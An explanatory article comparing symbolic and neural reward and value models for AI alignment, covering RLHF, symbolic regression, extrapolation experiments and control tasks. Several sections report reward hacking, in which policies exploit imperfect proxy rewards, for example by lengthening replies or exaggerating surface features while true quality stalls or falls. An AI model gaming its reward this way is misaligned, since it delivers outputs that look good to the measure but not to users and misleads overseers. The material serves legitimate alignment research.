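# Symbolic versus neural reward and value models for AI alignment

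## Reward models, value models and the two ways of building them

A reward model is a function that takes something an AI system has done, such as a chatbot's reply or a drone's maneuver, and returns a number for how good it was. Developers then train the system to earn higher scores. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, the system being trained is called the policy. For chatbots, the reward model is usually a large neural network trained on human judgments, and nobody can tell from its millions or billions of internal weights why one reply scored higher than another. Less research has gone into symbolic models, which express the same function in readable form, as a formula, a set of rules, a decision tree or a short program.

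The form matters because the reward model stands in for what people want. If it overrates some kind of output, training pushes the policy to produce more of it. A person who could read the model might catch the mistake before training, and a short formula might behave more predictably on unfamiliar inputs. But a short formula may leave out most of what makes a reply good.

### How a policy learns from a reward model

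The standard procedure for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes its appeal to the difficulty of writing down the traits people want in a language model as a reward function or conveying them through examples. Developers therefore work from comparisons. They start with a language model that already imitates good replies, have it write two replies to each of many prompts, and ask people which reply is better. They fit a reward model to these judgments. The policy then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. PPO keeps each adjustment small.

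The loop has one more part, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows as a separate reference model. This is normally a frozen copy of the starting policy, and it supplies a penalty for drift. The quantity to maximize becomes

average reward − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the policy behaves like its starting copy and grows as their behavior diverges. The constant λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

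Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n replies to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers like this method because the single number n controls how hard they are optimizing.

A value model estimates how much reward is still to come. For example, a drone that earns reward only for a soft landing has zero reward at an altitude of fifty meters, but the value of that state may be high or low, depending on how fast the drone is falling. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual loss for a value network, the squared difference between the prediction V(s) for the current state and the target r + γV(s′). Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below one. With r = 0, γ = 0.9 and a next state worth 8, the target is 7.2, and a prediction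 of 6 gives a loss of 1.44. Since the target contains the reward, any fault in the reward model passes into the value model. The value also depends on which policy will act from that state onward, so the value model's estimates go out of date as the policy changes. Both reward models and value models can be built as either neural networks or formulas.

### From comparisons to scores

People's comparisons have to become scores somehow, and the usual bridge is a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model ties the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B to the scores r(A) and r(B):

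P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. A raw reward score therefore has no meaning on its own until someone fixes a zero point.

Developers fit the scores by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler preferred A and 1.31 if the labeler preferred B. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes minimizing the sum of these losses over a dataset as ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation. The same loss can tune the constants in a formula, so the method doesn't require a neural network.

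In the neural version, developers take a language model and add a linear layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and reply into one number. The network computes such a number at every token (a word or word fragment). According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard method applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the number at the final token and discards the rest. Training then adjusts the weights until preferred replies tend to score higher. The network learns its own features from the text, so it can respond to tone, relevance and factual slips that nobody listed in advance, but it can also come to rely on something irrelevant without anyone noticing.

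### The symbolic route

Someone who wants a formula must first choose its features, which are named quantities such as a reply's word count or a drone's altitude. The network skips this step. The formula can't use anything the feature list omits, and the list can't be very long, because symbolic regression, the automated search for formulas that fit data, works on a modest number of inputs. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, notes that for high-dimensional data a tool must either select features itself or run after another method has selected them. Raw text is extremely high-dimensional.

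The next component is a list of permitted operators, such as addition, multiplication, division and the logarithm. PySR, the open-source library that Cranmer describes, also accepts operators that users define for their own field. Features, constants and operators make up expression trees. *Complexity-Aware Deep Symbolic Regression with Robust Risk-Seeking Policy Gradients* (Bastiani, Kirby and colleagues, 2024) gives the example x₁^c + sin(x₂), whose tree has six nodes. The plus sign is at the top. One branch leads to a power, with x₁ and the constant c beneath it, and the other leads to a sine, with x₂ beneath it.

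PySR searches the space of trees by imitating evolution. By default, it starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas. It repeatedly draws a small random group from one population, picks a formula from the group, usually the one that fits the data best, and makes a changed copy. The change may be a mutation, such as a new operator at one node, or a crossover, in which two formulas swap branches. The new formula replaces the oldest in the population rather than the worst, which keeps the search from settling too early on one design. Good formulas occasionally migrate between populations.

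The constants need separate treatment because they can take any real value, which makes the set of candidate formulas uncountably infinite. PySR pauses the evolution at intervals, simplifies each formula algebraically, and tunes its constants with a standard numerical optimizer. Cranmer explains that simplification must not happen too often because it can remove useful intermediate steps. For example, x·x − x·x simplifies to zero, but in its original form it is one mutation away from x·x − x·y.

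PySR outputs a list containing the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, which it measures by default as the number of nodes. The formulas worth considering form the Pareto front, which consists of every formula for which no other in the list is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose the best three-node formula has an error of 0.40, the best seven-node formula 0.15 and the best 25-node formula 0.14. Going from seven nodes to 25 reduces the error by only 0.01, so most people would take the seven-node formula. They might still hesitate if the extra terms cover a rare but dangerous case, which they couldn't determine from the error figure alone.

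Some methods automate that choice. Bastiani and colleagues work with deep symbolic regression, in which a neural network proposes formulas but is not part of the finished formula. They point out that earlier versions rewarded only fit and so tended to produce overlong formulas that reproduced the noise in the data. They instead use the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that rewards fit and penalizes complexity, so the user doesn't have to set the trade-off by hand.

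### Programs, linear models and decision trees

Program synthesis extends the search from formulas to programs, which can branch, loop, search a text for a phrase or call another tool, and need not reduce to one expression over a fixed list of numbers. Symbolic regression tests huge numbers of small variations against data, whereas a language model can write a plausible program from a description of the task, run it on examples and revise it. This can greatly reduce the data needed, because the language model has already learned much about what people consider a sensible rule. However, nothing in the method keeps the program short, and the language model's biases may end up in the code. The rule-based verifiers that check answers in mathematics and coding are programs of this general kind.

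Linear models are the simplest models related to both approaches. A linear reward model is a formula that computes a weighted sum of features. The designer fixes its structure, and only the weights are fitted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists linear functions among the model classes in use but warns that they can be misspecified. If the true preference is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, no choice of weights will make the model correct. For this reason, most of the recent work in that survey uses nonlinear functions.

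A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests (is the altitude below 100 meters? is the speed above 20?) and ends each path in a number. It is a set of nested if-then rules, and a person can follow any single path. Its output does not change between thresholds, so a policy gets no signal there that it is getting closer to a higher score. Experiments on linear models and trees are relevant to the case for formulas because all three map named inputs to a score through a finite structure that a person can inspect. The comparison does not hold for a tree with thousands of leaves, which is too large for a person to inspect in full.

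### Four tests, and what it means to audit

Accuracy is the most familiar test. For comparisons, Razin and colleagues define it as the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. When the target is a number, as with most value models, prediction error is used instead. Benchmarks vary in difficulty. On most questions in RewardBench 2, a test set from Malik and colleagues, the reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing scores 25% rather than the 50% expected with two options.

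High accuracy does not guarantee a good training signal. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling, benchmark accuracy correlated with the quality of the selected replies at 0.87. The link was much weaker with PPO. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality, and some high scorers did badly when they came from a different family of language models than the policy. Razin and colleagues partly explain this. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly but score the replies a policy is likely to write so similarly that the policy has almost nothing to learn from. They prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. Coarse rules and small decision trees can have the same problem, since they may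 give most replies an identical score.

Overfitting is the gap between a model's performance on the data it was fitted to and its performance on new data from the same source. Symbolic regression controls overfitting by penalizing complexity. Builders of neural reward models have usually controlled it by stopping after one pass through the data, although Malik and colleagues found that eight of their eighteen best models had been trained for two passes.

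The third test is out-of-distribution behavior, or how a model performs on inputs unlike the data used to build it. The fixed shape of a formula could help or hurt on such inputs. This test matters more for reward models than for most predictors because training a policy changes the replies that the reward model has to score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, notes that a reward model that predicts well on the original distribution of replies may not predict well on the distribution that the optimized policy produces.

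Resistance to exploitation is the hardest of the four. In a test of out-of-distribution behavior, an experimenter chooses the unfamiliar inputs, but under optimization the policy's search selects them and favors those the reward model scores too highly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. Researchers test resistance by optimizing against the reward model and measuring true quality independently. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), ordinary PPO lengthened the average reply of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, from 142 to 341 tokens, while overlap with the reference summaries barely improved. A KL penalty reduced the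 length only to 261 tokens.

Auditability is separate from all four, and is best defined by what a person can do with a model. They can read it and state what each part measures, trace it by recomputing a given score by hand, predict how the score will move if an input changes, and edit one term knowing what else will change. Writing a model as a formula doesn't guarantee any of these, since most readers would find a formula with 400 nodes as hard to understand as a small network. Auditability also depends on the reader. Cranmer argues that the simplest expression is the one its user finds most interpretable, and gives the example of the dilogarithm, a function that is common in particle physics but very odd to someone who studies fluids. The inputs matter too. If a two-term formula uses a "helpfulness" score from a neural network as a feature, a person can trace the result back only as far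 as that score.

### Over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of how policies exploit an imperfect reward model. The problem was already well known and is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

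They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. For best-of-n sampling the divergence follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, so that choosing the best of 1,000 replies corresponds to a d of about 2.4. Two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

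R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient α determines the early improvement, and β determines the damage that builds up with distance. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Over-optimization begins past the peak, where the proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

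Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where it still held. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so withstood more optimization. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped a lot, but making four passes over the same ones did not help. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

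Gao and colleagues' explanation of why the gold score falls also matters for symbolic models. If the proxy equals the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise, so the true gain is the apparent gain multiplied by Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise)). That factor is positive, so this kind of noise slows improvement but cannot reverse it, and the fall must come mostly from something else. Gao and colleagues attribute it to out-of-distribution failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They add that the proxy can also be seen as ignoring relevant features, a condition under which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that the loss of true utility can be unbounded. A short formula over a few features is designed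 to leave out most others, so how likely it is to remain a good proxy depends on whether the policy can vary the features it leaves out.

The setup's designers acknowledged its limits. The gold model was itself a network, so the curves show disagreement between two models, not between a model and human intentions. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

Later work has mostly confirmed the hump and made it more precise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Khalaf and colleagues proved that under best-of-n sampling, with a bounded true reward and standard assumptions, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can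 therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, which is the hump. They call the hump's peak the hacking threshold, beyond which more optimization lowers true quality.

A nearly flat line can occur in practice too. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of language models for legal reasoning, the proxy rewarded surface features of the text. Over about 15,000 scored outputs, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero, and the policy kept exaggerating the features until its outputs reached the length limit. Readable formulas take this sort of input, so being able to read their terms doesn't by itself protect against the problem.

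Gao and colleagues also predicted that if developers collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model over k rounds, keeping the total distance d the same, the gain would grow by βd log k, so each further round would add less. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. After a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. With retraining, it stayed positive even at large distances, and pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Improvement slowed after the third round for most methods, and a little over-optimization remained in every variant.

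The largest change to the 2022 picture concerns the effect of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. A developer should therefore keep K to about log M, since a larger budget risks over-optimization. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed √log M with an R² of 0.992. Over that five-hundredfold increase in data, √log M grows by a factor of only 1.4. Plain log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled replies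 that approximates reinforcement learning, and left full policy training and human labels to later work.

Their upper bound holds however one fits the proxy, but the proof assumes that the true rewards of different replies are independent, so a comparison gives no information about replies outside it. Under that assumption, the bound limits a formula as much as a network with the same comparisons. Using a formula assumes instead that the quality of an unseen reply depends on the same few features as the quality of the replies people compared. If it does, a formula fitted to a small dataset can do better than the bound suggests, but if the features are the wrong ones, the policy can raise its score by changing them without improving its replies.

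## Formulas and networks outside the data they were fitted to

Symbolic models have a reputation, mostly from physics, for extrapolating well, which means staying accurate on inputs beyond the range of the data. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) gives an example from fluid flow, where a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulent flow very badly, while the Navier–Stokes equations cover both. The equations work in new conditions because they are correct. Reward models also need to extrapolate, because training pushes the policy toward outputs that nobody has labeled, but a formula that merely fits the data is not guaranteed to do so.

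### Two formulas that agree on the data

Suppose a policy controls a single quantity x, such as the amount of detail in a reply, and the true reward is 6x − x². More detail helps until x = 3, where the reward peaks at 9, and hurts after that. Suppose every labeled reply has an x between 0 and 2.5, so more detail always looks better in the data. A search might well return the formula 12(1 − e^(−0.539x)), which rises and levels off toward 12. The formula is short and plausible, since many good things have diminishing returns, and it stays within about 0.13 of the true reward across the range of the data. The table compares it with the true reward and with a straight line that extends the true reward from x = 2.5 at its slope there, which is 1.

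| x | True reward | 12(1 − e^(−0.539x)) | Straight line from x = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.00 | – |
| 2 | 8 | 7.92 | – |
| 2.5 | 8.75 | 8.88 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 9 | 9.62 | 9.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.19 | 11.25 |
| 10 | −40 | 11.95 | 16.25 |

A policy that maximizes either substitute will push x as high as it can. If the limit is 10, the true reward falls to −40 while the substitute's score is about 12 or 16. The straight line is more dangerous because its score rises by another point for every unit of x. The exponential formula's score rises by only 0.76 between x = 5 and x = 10, so a modest KL penalty could stop the policy early. Both substitutes are harmless just past the data, because the true reward is still 8.75 at x = 3.5.

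The quadratic 6x − 0.9x² has poorly tuned constants but leads to a much better policy. Its largest error within the data is 0.63, about five times that of the exponential formula. But it peaks at x = 3.33, where the true reward is 8.89, so a policy that maximizes it loses almost nothing. Someone who chose between the two formulas by their fit to the data would choose the exponential, which leads to a true reward of −40.

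### How networks continue past their data

The straight line in the table is roughly what a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, a common kind of neural network, would produce. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. With a single input x, the graph of each first-layer unit is flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other. Adding these graphs together gives a graph made of straight segments, and further layers can add more bends but never a curve. A finite network has finitely many bends, so its graph continues in a straight line after the last one.

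Training mostly adjusts the bends that lie among the data, because only those affect the error. A few bends left over from the random starting weights may lie outside the data, so the network's slope can still change for some distance beyond it. With several inputs, the same argument holds along any straight path away from the data, although the final slope depends on the direction. The slope also depends on how finely the network follows the curve. In the worked example, a coarse network whose last segment joins the true values at x = 2 and x = 2.5 would continue beyond the data with a slope of 1.5 and predict 20 at x = 10.

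Networks with the older tanh and sigmoid units level off instead. Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that such a network with one input and one output approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training range. The speed depends on the network's weights, so we can't tell from this result alone how soon the flattening begins. In the worked example, a tanh network would end up looking much like the exponential formula.

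Infinitely many functions agree on any finite dataset, so extrapolation has no correct answer without some further assumption. Dakhmouche and Gorji assume Occam's razor and prefer functions that satisfy simple differential equations. Their broader argument is that a network repeats one kind of building block, which limits how it can behave far from the data, whereas a symbolic model can draw on powers, sines and exponentials. To test this, they combined sigmoid subnetworks of different depths into one network. Its extrapolation error fell from 1.17 to 0.08 on a sine wave and from 0.22 to 0.15 on a quadratic. On the tanh function, whose flat ends suit an ordinary sigmoid network, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data, the improvement shrank from 23% for the shortest forecasting window to about 1% for the longest. These results help explain why networks extrapolate badly,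 but Dakhmouche and Gorji fitted no symbolic models, so they didn't test whether formulas do better. Occam's razor is also a much safer assumption for a law of physics than for people's opinions of a reply.

The straight-line argument applies to plain ReLU networks, which are common in control tasks. But a reward model built on a language model usually rescales its internal representation to a fixed size just before the final linear layer, which limits how high the score can go. A score with an upper limit can still be exploited, as the exponential formula shows.

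### Comparisons on doubled ranges

Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, fitted neural networks and symbolic formulas to the same data. They sampled 10,000 points from each of 13 known equations with two to four inputs. For each equation, they trained a ReLU network with three to five hidden layers of 500 units. They also ran seven symbolic methods, including PySR and their own SeTGAP, ten times each, with a new dataset each time. They then doubled the range of every input and measured the mean squared error only on points outside the original ranges.

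SeTGAP distills the trained network into a formula. It varies one input at a time, uses a transformer to predict the shape of the network's response, merges these shapes into one formula and tunes the constants on the original data. It found the right form in all 130 runs, and the formula's error was lower than the network's on all 13 equations, often by a factor of thousands. A formula distilled from a network can therefore extrapolate much better than the network.

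The other six methods did less well, and PySR's results show how much depends on the equation.

| Equation | Network error | PySR error | SeTGAP error | PySR runs with the right form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: a product plus a sine wave | 431 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 6 of 10 |
| E5: a sine wave plus an exponential | 92,900 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 8 of 10 |
| E2: a quadratic plus a square root times a sine | 30.8 | 99.0 | 0.08 | 0 of 10 |
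| E4: a fourth-degree polynomial | 2,869 | 221,000 | 1.62 | 0 of 10 |
| E9: a difference of logarithms | 0.061 | 779 | 0.000003 | 1 of 10 |
| E13: a square root times a logarithm | 1.43 | 2.72 | 0.0000009 | 8 of 10 |

PySR beat the network on nine equations and lost on four. On E2, E9 and E13, the network beat every symbolic method except SeTGAP. Logarithms and square roots bend less and less as their inputs grow, so a straight-line continuation adds little error on E9 and E13.

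PySR's error varied greatly between runs. On E13, the mean error over ten runs was 2.72, with a standard deviation of 8.16. A standard deviation three times the mean is about as large as possible with ten runs, and it implies that one run produced nearly all the error. The same is true of E9, where the mean was 779 and the standard deviation about 2,330. Someone who ran the search once would probably have got a formula that extrapolated well, but might have got one that was very inaccurate.

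The wrong form is not always disastrous. In E9, nine of PySR's ten formulas had the wrong form, but only one caused serious trouble. On E1, PySR's first run returned 0.61x₀x₁ and missed the sine wave. The formula still stayed close to the truth, because the sine wave never adds or subtracts more than 1.1, while the product keeps growing. A formula seems to need the right form mainly in the terms that dominate far from the data.

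A method can also favor simplicity too much. The value of equation E8 is close to 2 unless one of its inputs is near zero, and TaylorGP, a method that favors short expressions, returned the constant 2 in its first run. Used as a reward model, that formula would give every output the same reward, so a policy could not learn from it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a similar advantage for formulas in *UniSymNet*. They compared two symbolic methods with an ordinary feedforward network and with support vector regression, an older machine learning technique, on problems with one or two inputs. All four methods fitted the training data for curves such as x³ + x² + x, but the symbolic ones stayed much closer to the true curves outside the training range. The test was easier than Morales and Sheppard's because the test intervals, which were twice as wide as the training intervals, included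 the training range.

Outside the fitted range, the terms available to a method matter at least as much as whether it is symbolic. In *Complex Equation Learner*, Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026) fitted four symbolic methods to 128 points with inputs between −2 and 2, then tested them on inputs from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4. SINDy, which builds a weighted sum from a fixed list of terms, had essentially zero error on polynomials both inside and outside the fitted range. On a logarithm of a quadratic, which was not in its list, its error was 1.1 inside the range and about 1,700 outside. EQL÷ trains a network whose units are mathematical operators, and even on a simple quadratic its error was 0.11 inside and 130 outside. Garmaev and colleagues treat a low error outside the range as a practical sign that a method has found the true expression. Applying this test to a reward model requires some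 labels from outside the range.

In all these experiments, the researchers generated the data from formulas, which gives formulas an advantage. Even then, a symbolic method can fail to find the true formula. Morales and Sheppard trained SeTGAP's transformer on expressions with at most seven operators, and SeTGAP failed on a benchmark problem in which the expression for one input needed eight. On 78 physics equations chosen to fit within its limits, it recovered about 61%. Its merging step also requires too much computation as the number of inputs grows.

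### When no formula carries over

Formulas can extrapolate badly even when they have only a few meaningful inputs and the target has no noise. In *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026) trained a network on snapshots of atoms arranged in a grid, each in one of two states. The network first reduces a snapshot to a few readable quantities, such as the average state of the atoms or how often neighbors agree, and a small ordinary network then turns these into an answer. The researchers used PySR to replace this second network with formulas fitted to its output. They tested the formulas on synthetic snapshots unlike the training data: disordered, fully aligned and alternating patterns, each with four atoms flipped at random.

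In one task, the network had to estimate the strength of a field applied during the experiment. The three formulas the researchers list had an R² between 0.82 and 0.92 on ordinary snapshots. R² is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse. On the disordered patterns, all three scored between −5.9 and −7.1. No formula that PySR found was at once simple, accurate on ordinary snapshots and robust on all the unfamiliar ones.

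For a reward model, the order of the scores can matter more than their exact values. On the aligned patterns, the simplest formula had a rank correlation of −0.90 with the network, so it put them in nearly the reverse order. The next formula on the list had a rank correlation of +0.90. This difference would have been hard to predict from their fits on ordinary snapshots, which were 0.82 and 0.91. A policy that used the first formula to choose among such inputs would have favored roughly the ones the network ranked lowest.

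The other task was to decide which of two phases a snapshot belonged to. A simple cutoff on the average state of the atoms matched the network's decision on every unfamiliar pattern. Formulas for the network's full numerical output were less reliable, even when they fit ordinary snapshots closely. One formula's R² fell from 0.99 on ordinary snapshots to 0.56 on the aligned patterns, while another's rose from 0.50 to 0.84. Cybiński and colleagues suggest that the decision is easier to reproduce because only the position of the boundary matters. A pass-or-fail reward may therefore carry over to new inputs more readily than a graded one, although it gives the policy a coarser signal. These tests measure how closely a formula matches the network, so a formula that disagreed with the network could in principle have been closer to the physics.

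In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, Ramlan and Kronberger (2025) observe that formulas from genetic programming, the evolutionary search behind PySR, can give extreme predictions outside the data because nothing constrains them there. They proposed using a steadier model's predictions as extra training data. They created new points near the sparsest regions of the data and labelled them with a neural network, a random forest or another formula. They used six datasets, including measurements of red and white wine with tasters' quality ratings.

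Extrapolation improved in 52 of the 96 combinations of teacher, student and dataset, and the improvement was significant in 43. Formulas benefited more often than not, but the best teacher varied. On one dataset, labels from a neural network cut the formulas' error by about half. On both wine datasets, which most resemble human judgments of quality, labels from a neural network made the formulas 16% to 31% worse, while labels from a random forest improved them by about 16%. A random forest averages many decision trees and gives constant predictions outside its training data, which may have kept the formulas from making extreme predictions.

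Ramlan and Kronberger also found that a model's accuracy within the data almost always predicted its accuracy outside it. They counted the sparsest tenth of the data as the extrapolation region, so their models rarely had to extrapolate far, and the result does not necessarily contradict the other experiments. Similarly, the exponential formula in the worked example is still within 0.34 of the truth near the edge of the data, at x = 2.75.

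Another remedy they describe is to constrain the shape of the formula, for example by requiring the output to rise whenever a certain input rises. In earlier work, Kronberger and colleagues found that such constraints improved extrapolation, especially with noisy data. But the constraints must also be true outside the data. In the worked example, the labeled replies would suggest requiring the reward to always rise with detail, which would rule out the true reward.

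### Noise and preference labels

Noise in the labels makes the correct formula harder to find, but the usual measures of fit barely change. Li and colleagues tested UniSymNet on the Feynman problems, a standard set of equations from physics, and counted a problem as solved if the formula differed from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor. UniSymNet solved 57% of the problems without noise, 51% at a noise level of 0.001, 45% at 0.01 and 28% at 0.1, where the random error is about a tenth the size of the signal. Over that range the number of correct formulas roughly halved, yet the average R² fell only from 0.979 to 0.960 and the formulas stayed about the same length.

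This happens because noise allows several forms to fit about equally well, and the search selects among them partly by length or by chance. It may drop a term whose effect is smaller than the noise, even if that term would dominate at larger inputs.

A formula with the right form can still have large errors outside the data it was fitted to. When Morales and Sheppard added noise equal to 5% of the spread of the target, SeTGAP's error on equation E3 was still only 0.02 within the data, but the noise raised its error outside the data from 0.3 to 165. The equation contains the term 0.15e^(1.5x₀), which is about 490,000 at x₀ = 10. An error of 0.001 in the exponent's coefficient shifts that value by almost 5,000. On E9, the noise led SeTGAP to a wrong form with an extra square root, yet its error outside the data was only 0.008. Steep terms magnify small errors in their coefficients, so a designer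 who wants a reward formula that tolerates small fitting errors has a reason to leave exponentials out of the list of operators.

These experiments added small random errors to numerical targets, but a preference label carries much less information than a number. In the worked example, the true reward, the exponential formula and the straight line all rise throughout the data. They rank every pair of labeled replies identically, as would a formula that returned x, so pairwise accuracy can't distinguish them.

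The only remaining evidence is how often people choose each reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward implies that people prefer the reply at x = 2.5 to the one at x = 2 68% of the time, and the exponential formula implies 72%. That difference would exceed two standard errors only after more than 400 judgments of the pair, and hardly any other pair within the data separates the formulas better. Careless or inconsistent labelers would raise the number of judgments needed. If noise of a tenth of the signal can halve the recovery of physics equations from 0.57 to 0.28, symbolic regression on ordinary preference data should often return the wrong form. A good score on held-out comparisons would not reveal the error.

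Labels from outside the range are far more informative. If people compare the reply at x = 2.5 with one at x = 5, the true reward implies that 98% will prefer the first, but the exponential formula and the straight line both predict that more than 90% will prefer the second. A few judgments would therefore suffice to reject both. This may help explain why collecting new comparisons on the policy's own outputs reduced over-optimization in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

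Such labels help networks too. If a ReLU network had learned the true curve up to x = 5, its predictions would keep falling beyond that point by about 4 points per unit, reaching −15 at x = 10. The true value there is −40, so the prediction would be poor, but it would not push a policy toward x = 10. A formula corrected to 6x − x² would also predict the correct value.

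## Formulas as value and reward functions in control tasks

Control tasks are the setting best suited to formulas. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, so researchers don't have to decide which features to measure. A simulator can generate training points without labeling noise and test how well a candidate formula controls the machine. Researchers have used symbolic regression to build both value models and reward models for these tasks, mainly in experiments from around 2020.

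### Solving the Bellman equation with a formula

Kubalík, Derner and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced three ways to find a value model in closed form. All three rely on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the value of the state that follows:

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor, which was 0.95 in the experiments. Suppose one action earns −2 and leads to a state worth −10, while another earns −3 and leads to a state worth −7. The first action's value is −2 + 0.95 × (−10) = −11.5, and the second's is −3 + 0.95 × (−7) = −9.65. The current state is worth the higher of the two, −9.65. A policy can use the same calculation to choose actions, and would take the second action here.

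Symbolic value iteration starts with a rough formula for V and uses it to compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation at every training state. Symbolic regression then fits a new formula to these target values, and the cycle repeats up to 50 times. Symbolic policy iteration uses the current formula only to pick an action in each state. With the actions fixed, it searches for a formula in which V(s) − γV(s′) comes close to the immediate reward, which in the example is −3. The direct method runs one long search, instead of iterating, for a formula that makes the two sides of the Bellman equation agree, and recomputes the best action for every candidate.

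The 2019 version of *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning* tested its methods on four simulated systems. A motor had to reach a set speed despite friction. A pendulum had to swing upright with a motor too weak to lift it in one go, so it had to swing back and forth first to gain energy. A double pendulum had to balance upright, and two electromagnets had to move a steel ball along a rail. The researchers ran each method 30 times and, from each run, kept the formula that reached the goal in the most simulations. The table gives results for a search method called single node genetic programming, showing how many of the 30 runs produced a formula that succeeded from every starting state.

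| Task | State variables | Direct | Policy iteration | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor with friction | 1 | 11 | 22 | 30 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0 | 27 | 28 |
| Steel ball | 2 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The search method also mattered. Value iteration with multi-gene genetic programming, which builds a formula as a weighted sum of several smaller ones, succeeded in 29 runs on the pendulum but only four on the steel ball.

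A formula's Bellman error, which measures how far it is from satisfying the Bellman equation, was a poor guide to how well it worked. On the friction task, the formulas from value iteration had an error of about 2.6 and succeeded in every run, while most of those from the direct method failed despite an error of only 0.3. The researchers also built a conventional value model for each task by interpolating between points on a grid. On the double pendulum, this model had a Bellman error of 0.000008 but succeeded from only three of 13 starting states, which they attributed to the coarseness of the grid. Alibekov, Kubalík and Babuška (2019), in *Proxy Functions for Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, report the same problem with formulas fitted to a known value function, where the mean squared error could be very low even though the resulting policy was far from optimal.

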